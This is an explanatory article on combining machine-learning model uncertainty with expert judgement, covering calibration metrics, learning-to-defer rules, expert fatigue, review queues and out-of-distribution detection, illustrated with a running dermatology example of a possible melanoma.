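# Expert-in-the-loop confidence: combining model uncertainty with expert judgement on ambiguous cases

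## What does it mean to combine a model's uncertainty with an expert's judgement?

Expert-in-the-loop confidence is a family of methods that use both a machine-learning model and a human expert to decide how sure to be of an answer. The model supplies a probability, and the expert supplies a judgement, sometimes with a probability attached. Medicine is the usual setting, but *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) mentions content moderation, where software catches obviously prohibited posts and people rule on the doubtful ones, and astronomy, where one project combined classifications from volunteers and a neural network to find supernovae.

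Suppose, as a running example, that a clinic photographs a dark spot on a patient's back, and a model assigns a 70% probability to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and 30% to a nevus, an ordinary mole. Ten dermatologists look at the same photograph. Six answer melanoma and four answer mole. The clinic has to decide whether to take a biopsy, which means cutting out tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. How sure should it be that the spot is melanoma? It could use 70%, 60%, or some figure computed from both. None of these is obviously right, partly because the 70% and the 60% may not be estimates of the same thing.

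### Why a case is hard

A spot on the skin may have features of two diagnoses even when the photograph is sharp and the patient is typical. Competent dermatologists with the same information then give different answers, which makes the case ambiguous.

A case may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) notes that dermatology models do worse on skin colours that are rare in their training images. A dermatologist who sees similar patients every week may still find such a case easy.

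The photograph may also lack the information needed to decide. It may be out of focus, or the answer may depend on something a photograph can't show, such as whether the spot has grown since spring. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) points out that doctors would normally ask the patient or order a test. Doctors who label images for a dataset can't do either.

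These categories overlap because missing information is a common cause of disagreement, but their remedies differ. A better photograph resolves the blurred case but doesn't help when a spot looks like both diagnoses even in a sharp image.

Disagreement is also weak proof of ambiguity. Stutz and colleagues separate two sources of it: too little information in the input, and unreliable labelling by people who are inexperienced, biased or struggling with the labelling tool. Better training can make labelling more reliable, but it can't supply information missing from a photograph. It is hard to tell from a 6–4 split alone which source caused it. Unanimity can mislead too, because all ten annotators will label a melanoma as a mole if it looks exactly like one.

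Machine learning has its own, older division. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, set out one way to compute both for a yes-or-no question. Train several models on the same data from different random starting points (an ensemble). Let pᵢ be the probability that model i assigns to melanoma, and p̄ the average over the models. Then

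p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the spread between the models is the epistemic part, and the uncertainty within each model is the aleatoric part. If ten models all output 70%, the total is 0.21 and all of it is aleatoric. If seven output 100% and three output 0%, the average and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A clinic that sees only the average cannot distinguish between these cases.

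Ambiguity is then aleatoric, and unfamiliarity is mostly epistemic. Missing information fits less neatly. Khalin and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible even with additional data, whereas *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds jointly, describes it as falling when someone measures more features per case. Both statements hold, because "data" means more patients in one and more facts about this patient in the other. (More facts help on average. They can still make a particular case less clear, as when a harmless-looking mole turns out to have bled last week.)

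*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that epistemic uncertainty needs dividing as well. Young constructs a problem in which all the training data come from one region, where labels are fair coin flips, but the model must predict labels in another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. More examples from the training region do not reduce the model's uncertainty about that bit, while a single label from the other region removes it. In the clinic, more photographs of pale backs may likewise do nothing to improve a model's predictions about spots on the soles of the feet, so advice to collect more data is only useful if it specifies where the data should come from. Young also proves that an ensemble's members can come to agree without any fall in epistemic uncertainty, so a small spread between their predictions does not guarantee that the uncertainty is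 low.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and calls the two-way view too simplistic for machine learning, where researchers use it in different ways. The terms are still used as shorthand, but when deciding what to do about a particular spot, it is more practical to ask whether another opinion, another photograph, or a model with different training would help.

### Measuring confidence

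Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often answers given with it are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a well-calibrated weather forecast, where it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so the outcome for a single lesion can't confirm or refute a predicted probability of 70%. Calibration also depends on how the cases are grouped. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the weakest form, in which a model uses the overall rate of each answer as its predicted probability for every case. These predictions match the population frequencies exactly but give a patient no information about their own lesion.

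Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. Sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the number in all.

Suppose two models classify the same 100 lesions. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every lesion and gets 80 right. Model B assigns 90% to 50 lesions, of which it gets 45 right, and 70% to the other 50, of which it gets 35 right. Both have an ECE of zero. If a dermatologist has time to review only 50 lesions, Model A's confidence scores provide no basis for choosing which ones. A random half will contain about 10 of Model A's 20 mistakes, while the 50 lesions with Model B's lower confidence contain 15 of its 20.

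The Brier score picks up some of this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Model B scores 0.09 on its confident half and 0.21 on the rest, which averages to 0.15. The difference of 0.01 is easy to overlook. The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this means only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

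The reviewing dermatologist needs confidence scores with good discrimination, meaning that they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model B has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 15 = 675 of them and equal confidence in 750, so the AUROC is (675 + 375) / 1,600, or about 0.66. Model A's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

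A third model, C, has the opposite fault. It gives the same answers as B and ranks them in the same order, but it assigns 99% confidence where B assigns 90%, and 95% where B assigns 70%.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mistakes among the 50 lesions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 15 |
| Model C | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 15 |

Rescaling a model's scores without changing their order does not change its AUROC. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about ranking measures in general. Model C is therefore as good as B for choosing which cases to review, but much worse for anyone who takes "95%" literally.

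Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. Suppose Model B's confidence were reversed, with 90% on the half where it gets 35 right and 70% on the half where it gets 45 right. If all 100 lesions go in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. If each half has its own bin, the ECE is 0.20. Hanada and Futami (2026) warn about this kind of cancellation inside a bin in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*.

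### Right about what?

These calculations assume that somebody knows which answers were right. For the spot on the patient's back, "right" could mean agreement with the eventual outcome, here the biopsy. The target could instead be the expert label distribution, which is the share of experts who would give each answer. The ten dermatologists put it at 60–40. The same image can have both kinds of label, as in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, where each has one from a majority of dermatologists and another from a biopsy. An ECE near zero shows only that confidence matches the target the evaluator chose, so it would be good practice for everyone to name the target for every ECE they report, as Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) do in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*.

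The expert distribution lets the clinic check the model on a single lesion by comparing its 70% with the dermatologists' 60%. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) proposes this kind of case-by-case comparison. A biopsy result is yes or no, so checking calibration against biopsies takes many lesions.

When experts' errors lean in one direction, a model can match their votes but not the biopsy results, or the reverse. Suppose cautious dermatologists answer "melanoma" for 90% of melanomas and 30% of moles. In a large group of lesions, half melanomas and half moles, the average share of melanoma votes will be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. A model that outputs 60% for the group matches the votes but overstates the rate of biopsy-confirmed melanoma by ten points, while a model that outputs 50% matches the biopsy results but looks underconfident when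 scored against the votes.

Averaging the answers of more dermatologists only gives a more precise estimate of the 60%. Majority voting helps little. If three dermatologists vote on each lesion and make their mistakes independently, the majority still answers "melanoma" 59% of the time. Hanada and Futami show how to correct the bias when the error rates are known, by subtracting the false-positive rate from the vote share and dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Here that gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or one half. Their correction assumes that, for a given true diagnosis, experts' error rates do not vary with the model's score. That assumption fails if the lesions that are hard for the model are also hard for the dermatologists, and those are the lesions a clinic wants help with.

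In practice, people often use the voted label, the answer most annotators chose, instead of either target. Lionetti and colleagues object that this treats a lesion with six votes out of ten like one with ten out of ten. Baan and colleagues show that it can also make a good model look miscalibrated. For example, if a model reproduces the expert distribution perfectly on lesions that all split 60–40 towards melanoma, its top answer always matches the voted label. It is therefore 100% accurate at 60% confidence, and its ECE is 0.40. Lowering that error would require the model to give melanoma a higher probability than the share of experts who chose it.

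The term "true label" adds to the confusion. Tao and colleagues use it for an answer drawn from the distribution of expert opinion, while Hanada and Futami use it for the underlying fact, so a low "true-label" error means something different in each paper.

Whether a model should predict the outcome or the spread of expert opinion depends on the question. A patient wants to know whether they have cancer, so there the model should predict the outcome. No test can settle whether a tweet is offensive, so the spread of informed opinion may be all there is to predict. Even in dermatology, the outcome is less certain than it sounds, because it is a pathologist's reading. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) calls the microscope examination the gold standard but adds that it can be inconclusive for borderline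 lesions and thin melanomas. Having a senior colleague break a tie doesn't remove the reliance on opinion. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an adjudicator's label is one more expert opinion. Clinics also mostly biopsy spots that already look suspicious, so good calibration on biopsied lesions is weak evidence of good calibration on the ones doctors left alone.

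### What the experts are for

The clinic can use its dermatologists in several ways. In deferral, it hands the case to a dermatologist, whose answer is final. The simplest rule is to defer when the dermatologist is more likely than the model to be right. In combination, the clinic computes one answer or probability from both the dermatologist's judgement and the model's. In assistance, it shows the model's 70% to the dermatologist, who then decides. Experts can also help before the patient arrives, by providing labels for training or recalibration. These may be labels chosen by vote or soft labels, which spread probability over several answers, such as 60% melanoma and 40% mole.

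The uses depend on different properties of the model's confidence. If the clinic has a fixed number of review slots and a dermatologist who is equally good on every lesion, deferral needs only discrimination, and Model C would work as well as Model B. Deciding whether to defer at all requires calibration, because it means comparing the model's chance of being right with the expert's. Combination needs calibration too, because the calculation uses the model's probability directly and an inflated 95% can outweigh a correct dermatologist's judgement. With assistance, much depends on how the reader interprets the model's confidence. With labels, the choice of target comes first, since a model that learns from dermatologists' votes learns their caution as well as their skill.

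Deferral, combination and assistance all aim for complementarity, meaning that the expert and model together do better than either alone. This is easiest when they have different information. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things that no medical AI system could. The ten dermatologists in the running example had only the photograph, the same as the model, but a dermatologist seeing the patient in person could ask whether the spot has changed.

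## Which cases should be sent to an expert?

The simplest policy is to hand over every case on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best tradeoff between errors and rejected cases. The right threshold depends on how bad a handover is compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a handover has a loss of c, a model that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p when it answers. Handing over is therefore better when 1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c. For example, if the loss from a dermatologist's review is a fifth of the loss from a wrong answer, the threshold is 80%.

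This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. At an 80% threshold, Model B would send an expert the half of its lesions on which it was 70% confident. The overconfident Model C, which gave the same answers, would send none, and all 20 of its mistakes would go uncorrected.

Chow's rule also has no term for how accurate the expert is on each case. A fixed c makes sense if the expert is never wrong, or is wrong equally often on every lesion, but dermatologists find some lesions much harder than others.

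### Comparing the model with the expert

Research on "learning to defer" drops the fixed cost. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, charge the system for whichever mistake it ends up with, the model's or the expert's, and allow an extra cost for asking. Let p(x) be the chance that the model is right on case x, q(x) the chance that the expert is, and c the cost of asking, measured in wrong answers. If the model answers, the expected cost is 1 − p(x). If the expert answers, it is 1 − q(x) + c. Deferral is cheaper when

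q(x) − c > p(x)

With an infallible expert, q(x) = 1 and this is Chow's rule again.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a clinic has two lesions to assess, but its dermatologist has time to review only one. On case 1, the model is right with probability 0.55 and the dermatologist with probability 0.50. On case 2, the probabilities are 0.80 for the model and 0.95 for the dermatologist.

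| Review spent on | Case 1 | Case 2 | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| case 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| case 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

If the clinic uses a confidence threshold, it sends case 1 to the expert and ends up worse off than if it had asked nobody. Case 2 is worth reviewing as long as the burden of the review is less than 0.15 times the harm of a wrong answer.

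Ambiguous cases tend to look like Case 1. When a panel splits 6–4, a dermatologist picked from it at random is right at most 60% of the time. Suppose the model's 70% probability of melanoma is accurate for the spot on the patient's back. The dermatologist is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is below the model's 0.7, so the rule leaves the spot with the model.

That sum is a weighted average of the model's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An expert who sees only the photograph therefore can't outperform a model that has the true probabilities for that photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the expert needs extra information to do better than such a model. Real models don't have the true probabilities, though, so an expert can also do better where training data was scarce. The cases most worth deferring are hard for the model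 but easy for the expert, and many ambiguous cases are hard for both.

(All of this counts every mistake equally. A missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation lets each kind of error have its own cost. The clinic then compares expected costs instead of chances of being right.)

### Learning the rule from past answers

The clinic has to estimate p(x) and q(x) from past cases for which it has both the right answer and the expert's answer. The obvious method is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the two.

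Mozannar and Sontag give an example where training the classifier separately from the deferral rule goes wrong. The data contain two groups of cases, the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained alone, the classifier fits the line with the fewest errors overall and separates neither group well. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. But the clinic then depends on the expert, because the classifier may be poor on cases it never learned to classify.

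Their method trains both parts at once by treating "defer" as one more answer. For K possible diagnoses the network produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1. Call the share of the right diagnosis s_y and the share of deferral s_d. The loss on one case is

−log s_y − [expert right] × log s_d

where the bracket is 1 if the expert got this case right and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the share of the right diagnosis. The second raises the share of deferral, but only on cases the expert got right. The system defers when s_d is at least as large as every other share.

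This is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, which changes in jumps and so can't be minimised directly. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that a network also makes the best deferral decisions if it minimises the loss perfectly. At the minimum, the network assigns each diagnosis its true probability divided by 1 + q, and assigns deferral q / (1 + q), where q is the probability that the expert is right. If a lesion has a 70–30 split between two diagnoses and the expert is right 90% of the time, the network assigns 0.37 and 0.16 to the diagnoses and 0.47 to deferral, so the system defers.

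These shares give the expert's chance of being right as q = s_d / (1 − s_d). But the softmax allows s_d to rise above one half, which makes q greater than 1. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Capping it at 1 still left an expected calibration error of 7.58%.

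An alternative replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no estimates, one for each category and one for whether the expert is right. The estimate for the expert always lies between 0 and 1, and its calibration error was 3.01%. Accuracy was about the same or better on tasks that included skin lesions.

The softmax version is fine for choosing between the model and the expert, because that choice depends only on which share is largest. Calibration matters when the clinic wants to subtract a fee it didn't know at training time, or to rank cases by how much they would gain from a review.

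Choosing among several experts creates further problems. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the softmax loss gains a term for every expert who was right, so cases that all the experts find easy get the most weight in training. Adding a copy of an existing expert also shifts all the outputs, even though the best decision stays the same. They keep a softmax for the diagnoses and give each expert a separate yes-or-no estimate, which in principle recovers every probability the rule needs. On a dataset of clothing images, their loss beat the softmax version in all 36 matched comparisons.

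Whichever loss the clinic uses, an expert counts as right when their answer matches the label in the training data. If the labels are biopsy results, q measures how often the expert finds the cancer, but if they are panel votes, it measures how often the expert agrees with colleagues, so the system will favour experts who share the panel's habits, including its excess caution.

### How fine must the estimate be?

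Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of lesions on the face and on the trunk. The model is right on 75% of each. The dermatologist is right on 95% of the facial lesions and 65% of the trunk lesions. An estimate of q = 80% for every lesion is perfectly calibrated, because the dermatologist is right 80% of the time overall. Using this estimate, the clinic would send every lesion to the dermatologist and get 80% right. With separate estimates for face and trunk, it would send only the facial lesions and get 85% right.

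Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated estimate of q gives the best possible deferral if and only if the groups on which it is calibrated are fine enough to separate the cases where the expert is better from those where the model is better. In the clinic, separating face from trunk is enough. But if a dermatologist's strengths vary from lesion to lesion, the estimate has to vary with them, and it may then contain so much of the dermatologist's knowledge that the clinic hardly needs the dermatologist. The theorem also implies that the part of the system that estimates q should receive the model's own probabilities as an input, which most implementations leave out.

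In another version of the example, location makes no difference. The dermatologist is right on 95% of lesions when the patient can say how the spot has changed, and on 65% when the patient can't. Photographs from the two groups look alike. A rule that uses only photographs can do no better than the 80% average, so it sends every case to the dermatologist, and collecting more photographs can't gain the extra five points. The loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the model or the dermatologist is more accurate, for instance if the dermatologist were right 80% of the time even without the history.

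This is awkward because private information was the main reason to expect an expert to beat a good model. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the two judgements in such settings instead of choosing between them. But then the expert has to judge every case, so combining doesn't save expert time, which was the appeal of deferral. Their results also depend on both the model and the expert being calibrated, which is hard to verify in practice.

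Where possible, it takes less effort to collect the missing information before deciding. For example, a receptionist can ask whether the spot has changed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the system chooses both an expert and the extra information to give that expert. A source is worth using when it lowers the expected loss by more than its fee. If a patient's history would cut a dermatologist's error rate from 20% to 8%, it is worth a fee of up to 0.12 times the loss from one wrong answer. The same history may be worth nothing to a second dermatologist who would have been right anyway, so the best expert without the history may not be the best one with it. The system still has to choose before it has access to what the source contains.

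### When reviews are scarce

A clinic that can review ten cases a day should rank its cases by q(x) − p(x), the gain from expert review, and work down from the largest, stopping early if the gain falls below the cost of a review. Many systems instead rank cases by the model's chance of being wrong.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two review queues for answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They built 720 answers, planted errors in half of them, and allowed 144 (20%) to be reviewed. One queue ranked answers by the estimated chance of an error. The other ranked them by that chance multiplied by how easily someone could correct the error and how much it mattered, divided by the cost of a review, which was the same for every answer.

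The two queues contained almost the same number of the 360 wrong answers, about 142 in the first and 144 in the second. But the evidence could directly correct about 43 of the errors in the first queue, compared with 102 in the second. If only these correctable errors are counted as removed, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with the first queue and 71.6% with the second.

The second queue achieved its gain by prioritising numerical errors over other kinds. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by type, it reviewed none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and when they weighted the remaining errors by severity, it did worse than the first queue. They also set the correctability scores by hand and used fixed rules, not people, to decide what was correctable. A human reviewer who couldn't fix an answer might still stop it from going out, which their measure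 doesn't count as a benefit. The study is therefore good evidence that the two rankings differ, but weaker evidence that a real office should prefer the second.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about language models that carry out long tasks. They argue that how much intervening now would change the outcome matters more than how likely the task is to fail.

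### Thresholds with a guarantee

A clinic might prefer to set the error rate it will tolerate on cases that aren't sent to an expert, and then look for a threshold that meets it. Trying thresholds on past cases until one looks good is risky when there are few cases, because a bad threshold can look good by luck.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical tool, to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate among cases above a confidence threshold. The limit depends on the number of those cases and the number of errors among them, and it holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence. The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. A model with a true error rate of 10% gets 29 cases in a row right with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 5%. So if a model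 gets all 29 cases right, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most 10%.

That number applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. Trying 20 thresholds gives 20 chances for one to pass by luck, so each has to pass a test 20 times as strict, and the number of answers needed rises to 57, all of them correct. If any are wrong, more are needed.

Shen applied the procedure to eleven small open models on two multiple-choice tests, using 200 questions to set the threshold for each model on each test. The models stated their confidence as a number next to the answer. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test passed at a tolerated error rate of 20%, and none passed at 10%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, then erred on only 8.1% of the science questions it kept at the 20% setting, so a true rate below 10% is quite plausible, but 200 questions were too few to prove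 it. These models are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would pass more often, but it would need the same number of test cases for a given error rate.

The guarantee assumes that future cases come independently from the same source as the 200, so it may not hold on unfamiliar data. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the other test, which contains common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, one by 30.6 points.

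Even where the assumption holds, the certificate covers only the average error rate over the cases the model keeps. A clinic could meet a 10% limit overall and still have a 30% error rate on dark skin, if few of its patients have dark skin. The certificate also does not cover the deferred cases, where the expert may do no better than the model would have.

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't make a model easier to certify, because a threshold rescaled with them selects the same cases. It doesn't change AUROC either. One of Shen's models, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509, so a threshold on its confidence would select cases for review almost at random.

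### Experts who tire, drift or fall behind

The rules so far treat q(x) as fixed for a given expert and case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only about 72% by late morning. A drop that large can easily make an expert who was more accurate than a model less accurate than it.

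Mou and colleagues let the estimate of q depend on the time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right. They compared this with an ordinary deferral rule on three tasks. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the AUROC of the whole system rose from 0.792 to 0.837 for a simulated general group of radiologists. Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain shouldn't be taken literally.

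Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from the regular pattern in the expert's performance over time. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the result by at most 0.36 points, as long as the expert followed the usual pattern. A hospital might therefore get much of the gain from timing alone, without keeping a running record of someone's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues worry an employer could use to monitor them. Feedback helps more when the expert has an unusually bad day.

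Each case sent to an expert also tires them a little, which can make them less accurate on later cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account when choosing which cases to defer. In its simulation, the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as they handle more cases, for example from 90% up to 100% and eventually down towards 70%. The system learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible over a whole session, within a lower and an upper limit on how many cases it defers. It can therefore learn not to defer a morning case where the gain is two points if reviewing it would tire the expert before a case where the gain is fifteen.

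The method beat earlier ones at every share of deferred cases, but only with experts whose behaviour followed curves of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the expert never recovers during a session and that fatigue affects all cases equally. Mou and colleagues point out that real fatigue may depend on a case's difficulty, and a system tends to defer difficult cases.

Even a rested expert can have too much to do. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model whose uncertain answers join a queue for human review. They assume that the reviewers are always right, so Chow's rule applies again, except that the penalty for a handover grows with the queue. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.10 for a review and 0.01 for each time step a question waits, and reviewers finish one question every two steps on average. By their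 formulas, the model should hand over the last question of the day if its confidence is below 89% when the queue is empty, or below 71% when nine questions are waiting. Earlier in the day, a handover can also delay later questions. Taking the queue into account has no advantage if the reviewers always keep up.

The system described by Saketos and colleagues also has to learn, while it runs, how reliable the model's confidence is, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if it sends that answer for review. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy at that level and stop sending such answers, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which keeps reviews coming until there is enough evidence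 to stop.

A system's estimate of an expert's reliability can also go out of date. If the system stops deferring to a radiologist when she is tired, it cannot find out that she is better after lunch. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for changes in which experts are available and how reliable they are. The system occasionally chooses at random among the model's possible answers and the available experts. Under some technical assumptions, its average shortfall against the best fixed rule of the same type shrinks towards zero over time. In a clinic, though, a random choice means that some patients get a diagnosis from a source that is expected to be worse, or a diagnosis picked at random. A safer way to track the radiologist's reliability would be to send her a few extra cases while keeping the model's answer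 on file.

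## What changes when a case is unlike the model's training data?

Deferral depends on knowing how likely the model is to be right, which is hardest to know when a case is out-of-distribution. For example, a model trained only on melanomas and ordinary moles may be given a photograph of a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is neither. The model has to divide 100% probability between two wrong answers, and nothing in its training makes an even split likely, so it may assign high confidence to one of them.

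A simple two-way classifier's confidence rises as a case moves away from the boundary between the two diagnoses, even in regions where the classifier had no training data. The classifier computes a score z and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the training lesions scored between −3 and 3, their probabilities of melanoma ran from about 5% to 95%. An unfamiliar lesion with unusually strong colouring might score 8, which gives 99.97%.

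Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that low confidence measures doubt about which known label fits, while a clinic needs to know whether any known label fits. They tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. When thresholds on confidence and similar scores were set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed on average. Familiar photographs with several objects also commonly got low confidence, and the scores barely separated them from unfamiliar photographs (an AUROC of about 0.6). A clinic that relies on low confidence to catch unfamiliar lesions will therefore get many ambiguous but familiar ones instead.

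Unfamiliar cases are no easier to detect in medical images. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on four skin diagnoses, including melanoma and moles, and tested it on four others. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar lesions also accepted 82% of the unfamiliar ones.

### Other warning signals

Energy scores use the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Raw scores of 10 and 8 for two diagnoses give the same probabilities as 2 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The energy score also depends on how large the raw scores are, so it can flag the second case as one where neither diagnosis has much support. It fails when an unfamiliar lesion has features that strongly suggest a known diagnosis. In Ye and colleagues' skin-lesion test, it failed to flag 74% of the unfamiliar lesions.

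Distance measures compare a case with the training data, usually using the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. But training doesn't push a network to learn features that don't help it tell its own categories apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Irrelevant features also add noise. In their ImageNet tests, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image worked badly for others, so nobody could have picked them in advance.

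The clinic needs to know how much more probable an image is among unfamiliar cases than among familiar ones. Density models estimate only how probable it is among familiar ones. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement that averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with the same spread. A perfect density model of the familiar cases rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although a value of 2 is much more likely to come from an unfamiliar case.

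Young's objection applies to ensembles because their members can agree without having learned anything more about the case. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on models that approximate engineering simulations, notes that this happens when the members have learned similar solutions. Training an ensemble on more photographs of moles and melanomas may therefore reduce its members' disagreement about a carcinoma, even if the training data contains no carcinomas.

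The evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that on shifted data, five-member ensembles improved the likelihood of the true values by less than 3% over a single model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that a standard measure of ensemble disagreement separated familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, although this could depend on the kind of shift. The comparison didn't include plain confidence, so it doesn't show that disagreement works better than that.

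### Learning when an ensemble fails

An ensemble's total uncertainty already includes the disagreement between its members. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) tested whether disagreement alone is a better guide to errors than total uncertainty, which they measured by the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy is higher when a prediction spreads its probability more evenly. They simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members, with some cases from a shifted group on which the members' answers scattered more. When reviewers could check 10% of the cases, ranking by disagreement alone found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking by entropy. A score designed to use the scatter as well as the average gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. Larger ensembles made shifted cases easier to recognise but left less to gain from doing so, because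 averaging cancels more of the members' individual noise. Real ensembles may also share systematic errors, which the simulation doesn't fully represent.

*DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict when an ensemble is wrong. Three or five classifiers each assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses, and the method takes a weighted average. It then computes two numbers for each image: the highest average probability and a figure that Hong and colleagues call disagreement. The small network learns from a separate set of labelled images which combinations of these numbers go with errors. It then estimates the chance of error for each case, and the system refers the case if that estimate exceeds a threshold chosen to balance accuracy, calibration and the number of referrals.

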